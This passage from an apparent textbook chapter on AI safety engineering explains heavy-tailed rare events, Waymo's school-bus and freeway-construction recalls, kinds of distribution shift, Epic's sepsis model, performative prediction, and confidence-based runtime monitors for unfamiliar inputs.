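A sample of N scenes will miss most types of scene whose probability is well below 1/N. In a light-tailed distribution, probabilities fall so fast from one type to the next that the missing types have little total probability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, probabilities fall slowly, and no exponential curve bounds them, according to Abrecht and colleagues. The rare types are so numerous that together they remain important.

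A power law is a simple example. Rank the types from most to least common, and let the type at rank k have a probability proportional to 1/kᵃ, where a is greater than 1. The types rarer than about 1/N start at a rank proportional to N to the power 1/a. Adding up the probabilities beyond that rank gives a missing probability proportional to

$$N^{-(1-1/a)}$$

If a is 2, the missing probability varies inversely with the square root of the number of scenes, so halving it takes four times as many scenes, compared with 32 times as many if a is 1.25. The table applies these rates to the example fleet above, starting from the same 2,000 unfamiliar scenes a day.

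| Scenes in the data | Light tail | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 200 | 632 | 1,262 |
| 100 million | 20 | 200 | 796 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 63 | 502 |

These curves are illustrative and don't estimate the exponent for real roads, but they show why early progress is a poor guide to later progress. All three fleets meet unfamiliar scenes at the same rate after a million scenes of data, but with a thousand times more data, one still meets two a day and another 502.

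After developers find a rare type of situation, they still need enough examples to train the network on it. If it occurs once in ten million scenes and the network needs 50 examples, they will have to collect about 500 million scenes from ordinary driving. They can shorten this by staging the situation, simulating it or searching for it deliberately, much as Gupta and colleagues chose where to collect more data for their indoor robot. These methods make a known problem much faster to fix, but they help less with discovering problems that nobody has described yet.

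A heavy tail of scenes need not produce a heavy tail of failures, because one general rule can handle thousands of rare types. For example, a car that brakes for any large object in its path does not need to recognise each kind. The practical question is how many rare situations such rules do not cover.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis cover enough distance to meet rare situations regularly. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, they passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October. At that rate, the fleet would meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every five weeks. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years.

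The agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The car passed close to students getting off and continued past the extended stop arm. Given how far the fleet had driven, officials thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

In its December 2025 filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the behaviour that led to the recall to an interaction between two parts of its software. The cars already had features that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo wrote that the older features had not caused this behaviour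 before the release.

The cars already had a rule for stopping at school buses. A description of the domain would have included a bus with its stop arm out, and the developers could have had thousands of recordings of one. But the description would probably have omitted the position that mattered here, in which the new prediction method would treat the stationary car as an obstruction. Good coverage of school buses under the old software was therefore weak evidence about how the new release would behave.

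Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

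A week after the update, an official at the agency asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that documented 19 incidents (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district wanted the cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But at least three incidents in the district had occurred after the update (Axios, *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times*, 2025).

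A later case shows that the same behaviour can have another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No crash occurred. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

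The car had stopped correctly and sent a relevant question to a remote assistant, so this incident did not simply repeat the error Waymo described in its recall. The account is preliminary and does not show how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Claims Journal reports that investigators will examine what caused those later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny notes that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

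Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, most of the later incidents may have happened in the winter, and the problem may now be much rarer. But citations don't cover every incident. Waymo's first known case did not lead to one, and neither the company's 12 citations nor the district's 19 incidents is a total for the whole fleet. Calculating a rate would require finding all the incidents in a consistent way and knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus.

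### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The company had therefore reached its first 100 million miles before this service started. Even that many miles are limited evidence about freeway driving, a part of the domain that the public service had not yet entered.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that in Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

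According to the filing, the software gave inappropriate priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The updated software recognises such zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more help from remote staff. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

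The 13 events in that account happened on only three days, 12 of them on two of those days. Every car in the fleet runs closely related software, so a closure that misleads one car can mislead the next. A software update can also give every car the same fault, which doesn't happen with human drivers. The clustering makes coverage harder to judge too, because 13 incidents may represent only a few distinct situations.

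The failures happened again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

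On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The same day, Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its service on city streets and continued some freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. The DMV said the Burlingame incident had occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

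Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the second recall came after a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A developer could easily list "officer directing traffic" and "temporary obstruction" as separate conditions without testing this sequence of the two.

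| Subject | Date | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall | Filed 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction recall | Decided 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, finished 29 June 2026 |
| School-bus recall query | Opened 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Adequacy of the 2025 update under review |
| Closed freeway lanes recall | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, permanent remedy in development |
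| Manual traffic control recall | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, finished 6 November 2026 |

The counts differ because the recalls cover different vehicles. The June recall included only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver. The November figure comes from Rivers, who understands both recalls to cover the entire fleet, including the newer sixth generation.

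Suspending freeway rides removes a hazardous scenario by shrinking the ODD. Waymo used the same approach for flooding. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that could be impassable. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Such restrictions are effective as long as the company can recognise the excluded condition in time. Keeping cars out of every flooded or newly closed lane is much harder than keeping them off all freeways, because it again requires knowing where those lanes are.

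### The chain of causes

Waymo's filings contain enough detail to apply the ISO chain to the failures before each update.

| Link | School buses, autumn 2025 | Freeway construction, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The software could put clearing the way above remaining stopped | The software recognised construction zones unreliably, gave other hazards too much priority, or both |
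| Triggering condition | A stop at which the new prediction method treated the car as an obstruction | Ramp closures in Phoenix and lane closures marked by cones in the Bay Area |
| Output insufficiency | A wrong estimate that the car was in the way | A missed construction zone or a wrong ranking of hazards |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drove on while the bus still had its signals active | The car entered the zone and drove at speed |
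| Harm | No collisions related to the behaviour | No collision in Waymo's account |

The evidence for what the cars did is stronger than the evidence for why they did it. School officials, the California DMV and video footage support the accounts of the cars' behavior. The explanations come from Waymo, which has the software and the logs. They are plausible and specific, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The filings also do not identify which functions used neural networks, so nobody can attribute these failures to deep learning alone.

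Much less is publicly known about the failures after the updates. NHTSA has yet to determine why cars continued to pass school buses. Waymo attributes the autumn freeway incidents to "unusual circumstances" and is still developing a remedy. The June update may have missed some kinds of closure, corrected them only partly, or left a separate weakness in place. If new kinds of closure caused the incidents, the long tail is the main problem, but if the cars failed again at closures like those in May, the correction or its testing was inadequate.

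### How a good average can hide a recurring failure

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, over all the miles they have driven without a human driver. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes both figures and the company's description of the recent freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane events that led to the November recall.

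These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark. A fair benchmark has to match the type of road, the city and the time of day, and count crashes in the same way for people and for robotaxis. An average over many miles on city streets is also weak evidence about the safety of a recently opened freeway service. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. One crash cannot confirm or refute a percentage, but the absence of injuries in the freeway incidents does not describe the whole record.

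Both percentages could be exactly right despite the recalls, because a crash rate counts only collisions. A car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything does not raise the rate, however often this happens. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn are also too few to show that such events are safe. Even if one in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11 incidents, assuming the incidents were independent.

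A rare failure would hardly change the average rate of injury crashes even if it caused injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles and robotaxis have 72, which is 82% fewer. The robotaxis meet a confusing lane closure once every 100,000 miles, enter it one time in ten, and injure someone in one of every 100 entries. Over 100 million miles, they would meet 1,000 closures, enter 100 of them and have one additional injury crash. The total would rise from 72 to 73, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.75%.

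Measured over all miles, the cars in this example remain much safer for passengers as a group than human drivers. But if we count only the dangerous encounters, when the fleet meets such a closure, one car in ten drives into the area where people are working behind the cones.

The average still matters because, if Waymo's figures are right, replacing its cars with human drivers would cause more injuries, and a regulator who looked only at the construction zones could make the roads more dangerous overall. But an average cannot show that a company has corrected a particular failure. Koopman and Widen therefore propose treating safety as a set of constraints that require acceptable total risk and also limit specific harms. California has set a condition of the second kind by requiring Waymo, before it returns to the state's freeways, to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond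 to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there.

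## Distribution shift: when use differs from development

A failure rate that engineers measured on city streets may not hold on freeways, however carefully they measured it. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. The shift can arise because the world has changed since developers collected their data, because they collected it under different conditions from those of use, or because people change their behaviour in response to the model.

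### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. We can write the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of four quantities changes. p(x) is how often an input x occurs, and p(y∣x) is the probability of a label y given that input. p(y) is how often a label occurs, and p(x∣y) is the distribution of inputs with that label.

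| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y∣x) | A car whose network learned from daytime images drives at night |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x∣y) | A disease is rarer at a new hospital, but patients who have it show the same signs |
| Concept shift | p(y∣x) | p(x) | Doctors lower the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, so the same reading gets a different label |

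Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that was missing from the training data, such as the electric scooter. This is the extreme case, where p(y) rises from zero.

One event can cause several kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. The unfamiliar vehicles are a covariate shift. Driving on the left also changes the correct answer for some familiar inputs, such as which lane to turn into, and that is a concept shift. When developers retrain after a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, and they need to add examples of the new inputs. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, so leaving them in the training data does harm.

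### The same test at two hospitals

Label shift can make a medical test much less useful even though the test works as before. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result for 95% of those who do not (its specificity). One hospital uses it on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, and another uses it to screen a population where 2% do.

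| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without it | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 27% |

Sensitivity and specificity depend only on p(x∣y), so they are the same at both hospitals. The second hospital has fewer ill patients to detect and more healthy patients who could be flagged by mistake.

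A hospital that knows how common the disease is in the screened population can correct for this without retraining. On the ward, the odds that an alarm was right were 180 to 40, or 4.5. The odds of having the disease were 200 to 800 (0.25) on the ward and are 20 to 980 (about 0.02) in the screened population, so they are about 0.082 times as high in screening. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.082 gives odds of 0.37 that an alarm in screening is right, or a probability of 27%. The calculation fails if p(x∣y) changes too, for instance because screening finds milder cases that look different.

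Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its performance at four American health systems, using an alarm threshold at each that caught 60% of cases. The model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the alarms at MetroHealth were correct, compared with 26% at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients (1.8% compared with 6.4%). If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

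### Changes in the world and mismatches in the data

The three definitions describe what changed but not why. Abrecht and colleagues' distinction between domain mismatch and shift over time is useful for identifying the cause.

A mismatch results from the developers' own choices of camera, image processing or simulator, so before release they can compare the development data with recordings from the finished system and replace whatever does not match. They cannot control shift over time or collect future data in advance, so they have to monitor the system after release and retrain it when necessary.

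Control is split when one company trains a model and another decides where to use it. A vendor that sells the same model to hundreds of hospitals cannot match its training data to all of them. Each hospital can still test the model on its own patients before deploying it, so the mismatch is avoidable, but not by the vendor alone.

Mismatch in the test data is particularly troublesome because it can hide a loss in performance. If only the training data come from the wrong camera, testing with the right one will reveal the loss. But if the test data come from the wrong camera too, the developers get a good score that does not apply to their product. Abrecht and colleagues add that deliberately varying the cameras can help, because training on several exposes the network to more variation and testing on an additional one shows how well it handles a change.

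### Cues that work only in the training data

A covariate shift can do harm because real networks learn p(y∣x) only approximately, often by relying on cues that predict the label only in the training data. A network that had learned the correct p(y∣x) for every possible input would still give the right answers if the frequency of those inputs changed.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of dogs photographed on grass. Training minimises the average error, regardless of whether a useful cue comes from the dog or the grass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is learning to tell dogs from cats, and that the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images while the animal's shape gives it for 90%. A network that could use only one cue would make fewer training errors with the background. If dogs and cats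 are equally likely to appear on grass in the images it is later used on, the background gives the right label half the time, while shape still works for 90%. A real network combines both cues, but it will rely on the background more than it should.

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The correct label for the whole image has not changed, so the example still counts as covariate shift, but the relationship between the label and the part of the image that the network uses has changed. An ordinary test does not reveal the problem, because images held out from the same collection contain the same lawns. Two networks can therefore get equal scores while relying on different cues.

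Neural networks often use texture as a shortcut. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, note that people easily recognise sketches and paintings of objects, whereas networks tend to depend heavily on the fine surface detail that such pictures lack. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this effect inside three image classifiers. They recorded which connections carried a large share of the signal for each class, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. On artistic versions of familiar objects, the average difference was only 17% to 34% as large as on ordinary photographs, so the classes were harder to tell apart inside the network as well as at its output. This result does not show which cues were missing, and three other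 measures they tried gave inconsistent results even on ordinary photographs.

In medicine, a model can learn a shortcut from doctors' own actions. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well in old records but comes too late to be much use as a warning. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance.

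### Importance weighting and its limits

Developers who know how conditions in use differ from those in their data can correct for a covariate shift by giving some examples more weight. If ℓ(x) is the network's average loss on input x, its expected loss in use is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

The two sides are equal because the probability in training cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each example carries the weight

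$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Developers can therefore use importance weighting to estimate the network's loss in use, or to train the network to reduce that loss, with examples they already have.

Suppose snow appears in 2% of the labelled images but 20% of the scenes the car will meet, and the network is wrong on 30% of snowy images and 5% of the others. Its unweighted error rate on the labelled images is 5.5%. Weighting each snowy image by 10 (20% divided by 2%) and every other image by about 0.82 (80% divided by 98%) raises the estimate to 10%, which is the correct error rate for the scenes the car will meet.

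If the training data contain no snowy images, the weight would be 20% divided by zero, and there would be no image to apply it to. Statisticians say the training data have no support in that region. The weighted average then covers only the other 80% of scenes.

The method becomes unreliable well before that point. With one snowy image among 10,000, that image gets a weight of 2,000 and determines a fifth of the estimate. A standard formula for the number of unweighted examples that would be equally informative is

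$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This gives about 3,800 for 200 snowy images among 10,000, and 25 for a single snowy image. With only one, most of the data are almost no help in estimating the overall error.

In practice nobody knows the probability of a particular image. Engineers can instead train a classifier to tell development images from images recorded in use, and calculate the weights from its output. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used such a classifier to sort artistic images from photographs. But if the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, as it might if they came from different cameras, the sets do not overlap and the weights are useless. The weights also make little difference once a very flexible network fits every training example exactly, because multiplying a loss of zero by any weight still gives zero.

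Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled data from its new setting, also assumes that the new inputs partly overlap with the old, according to Tamang and colleagues. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provided that all test data lie within the range of the pretraining data. In an open world, some inputs will fall outside that range before long.

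### Early measurements of the loss

The best-known experiments on distribution shift date from 2019 to 2022. The models they tested are now old, but their designs show how hard it is to separate the effect of shift from other factors.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare classifiers. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period and paying crowd workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test set, though it should have stayed the same. The model with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

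Chance could not explain this, because random error was only about one point. The results also did not fit the suspicion that developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test. If they had, newer models should have gained little on the new pictures, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

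*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by how often crowd workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. Those measurements are noisy, so matching on them can let in pictures that are harder than they seem. After remeasuring and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. The result weakens the claim that classifiers fail on equally difficult new pictures. It also means that the models lost about eight points because of a difference in selection that careful researchers had tried to prevent.

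*ControlledShifts* (2026) avoids this problem in tests of software that predicts the movements of road users. It splits one existing dataset by a chosen characteristic and withholds the unusual scenarios from training, so the training and test data have the same recording format and quality. Such a test can include only shifts that somebody has already recorded.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied change over time by training models on data from earlier years and testing them on data from later years. The last column below gives the best score in later years among the 13 training methods it compared.

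| Task | Earlier years | Later years | Best of 13 methods, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

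The first two columns of scores are for ordinary training. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where they are AUC. This is the chance, here as a percentage, that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The losses range from 4 to 18.5 points and average 11.5. (The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which these results do not reproduce.)

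No method was consistently better than ordinary training. A developer could identify the best method for each task only in hindsight, and even that method left a substantial part of the performance gap in most cases. Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell, so their results cannot show how often time causes such losses.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used data without abrupt changes. They fitted four types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, then measured how its error grew with age. They repeated this 20,000 times with random start dates and model ages. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

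In a study by Vela and colleagues, a neural network worked well on one weather dataset for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. The expected error of an unchanged model can rise only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, so something in the data must have shifted, even if a graph of the outcome looked stable. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. Their results do show that visible drift is a poor guide to when a model needs retraining. Only one of their four model types was a neural network, and it was a simple one.

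Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that performance declines gradually as inputs move away from the training data. Even so, failures can be sudden, as these were, because the world may change slowly for a year and then quickly. Operators therefore cannot count on a gradual decline over time that would let them notice the problem early.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model (0.5 is no better than chance). Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Yet it raised alarms in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alarms were correct.

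The move to a new hospital does not explain the whole difference. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after doctors had acted. Part of the gap is therefore a concept shift, because the same records could receive different labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

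Later studies confirmed the low average and found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

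Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets each hospital adjust it using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues found that it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at their four health systems and performed better than the first version at every site. This suggests that reducing domain mismatch helps, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method, so it is unclear how much the local adjustment contributed. The threshold at which the model detected 60% of cases still differed between sites. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Neither version is a deep network, so the problem is not specific to deep learning.

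### Whether large pretrained models narrow the gap

Many newer models first learn from very large and varied datasets, a stage called pretraining. CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, classified sketches and paintings far better than earlier models trained mostly on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise or whether its training data had simply included many sketches and paintings.

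Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 7.9% of the images in a large web collection, or about 16 million, were artistic pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural. These models did much worse on artistic pictures. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

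For a safety engineer, though, coverage is a benefit. A car that handles snow because its network was trained on snowy scenes is safer in winter, whether or not this counts as generalisation. The finding matters for conditions missing even from the larger collection, because a good score on sketches gives little reassurance about them.

Training on varied data seems to help models somewhat with unseen conditions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and found that diverse styles were essential for coping with a style absent from training. Surprisingly, they also found that a model that had seen only some classes of object in a style could do worse on the remaining classes in that style than a model that had never seen the style.

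Results from 2026 are mixed:

- **Satellite images.** *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that compares performance on paired datasets from different regions, sensors and periods. Eight models pretrained on Earth observation data lost roughly 15% to 20% under such shifts, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports, and were no more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet or trained only on labelled data.
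- **Tables of data.** *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that performance fell whether the models had learned from real data, synthetic data or both. The fall was largest for predicting childhood lead exposure across socioeconomic groups and very small for predicting voting across regions.
- **Images and text.** *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP that developers had hardened against deliberate manipulation. On natural variations they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, so protection against one kind of change did not carry over to another.

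*Beyond Accuracy* also found that the satellite models were more overconfident than general-purpose ones at every level of image corruption tested. A system that hands over control when a model's confidence drops would then do so too late. The cause of this difference in overconfidence is uncertain because the models differed in other aspects of their training.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) summarises evidence that pretraining has generally made language models more robust to distribution shift, but that they still have weaknesses under many shifts that occur in real products, including very long inputs and conversations with many turns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds new laws, dialects and software tools to the list, and warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Pretraining has therefore helped mainly under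 conditions that the training data cover, and a developer who does not know what the data contain cannot easily tell which conditions those are.

### When the model changes what people do

Every shift discussed so far would have happened without the model. But people also react to predictions, and their reactions change the data. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction. They replace the fixed distribution of ordinary training theory with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The expected loss becomes

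$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D(\theta)}[L(h_\theta(x), y)]$$

so changing the parameters changes both the predictions and the cases on which reality will judge them.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat more of these patients early, and only 20% develop it. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it predicts 20%, so doctors treat fewer of these patients early and more develop sepsis. If each percentage point of predicted risk leads doctors to prevent half a point of actual risk, repeated retraining gives predictions of 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which eventually settle near 26.7%.

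At that value the prediction matches what happens, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. But the prediction is a poor guide to treatment, because it understates the danger to an untreated patient. Retraining may also never reach a stable value. If doctors prevented 1.2 points of risk for every point predicted, the model would alternate between predicting 40% and predicting no risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough, but the proof requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally do not have.

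Robotaxis could also change how pedestrians behave. If pedestrians learn that the cars always stop for them, more people may step out in front of one, and the cars will encounter behaviour that was rare in recordings of human driving. Developers cannot record this reaction in advance, because it begins only when the cars are on the road. A small trial helps, but people may behave differently once they encounter such cars every day.

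The effect is also hard to measure after release. Wong and colleagues report that the rate of sepsis at their four health systems stayed in line with earlier years after the new model arrived. But all four had already been using alarms from the first version, so the steady rate doesn't show that alarms have little effect. To measure the effect, a hospital would have to withhold the alarms for a randomly chosen group of patients, which is hard to justify if doctors believe that the alarms save lives.

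## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation

Developers cannot collect every future input before release, so many add a runtime monitor. This program checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and raises an alarm when a prediction looks unreliable. A monitor can check the confidence that a classifier already attaches to each answer, but a classifier can assign high confidence to an object that belongs to none of its categories.

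### Confidence and calibration

For each class k that it knows, a classifier computes a number ℓₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A classifier's probabilities for the classes it knows always add up to 1. A network trained on cats and dogs can therefore be confident about an aeroplane with a feature that happens to distinguish cats from dogs (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

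Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. An input with logits of 2 and 1 gets the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as an input with logits of 12 and 11, although the second input may match the learned features far better.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers check this on labelled data similar to the training data, and the result applies only to such data. Suppose 300 of the next 1,000 objects belong to unknown classes and the network gives all 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. Even if it classifies 90% of the other 700 correctly, its overall accuracy is 63%.

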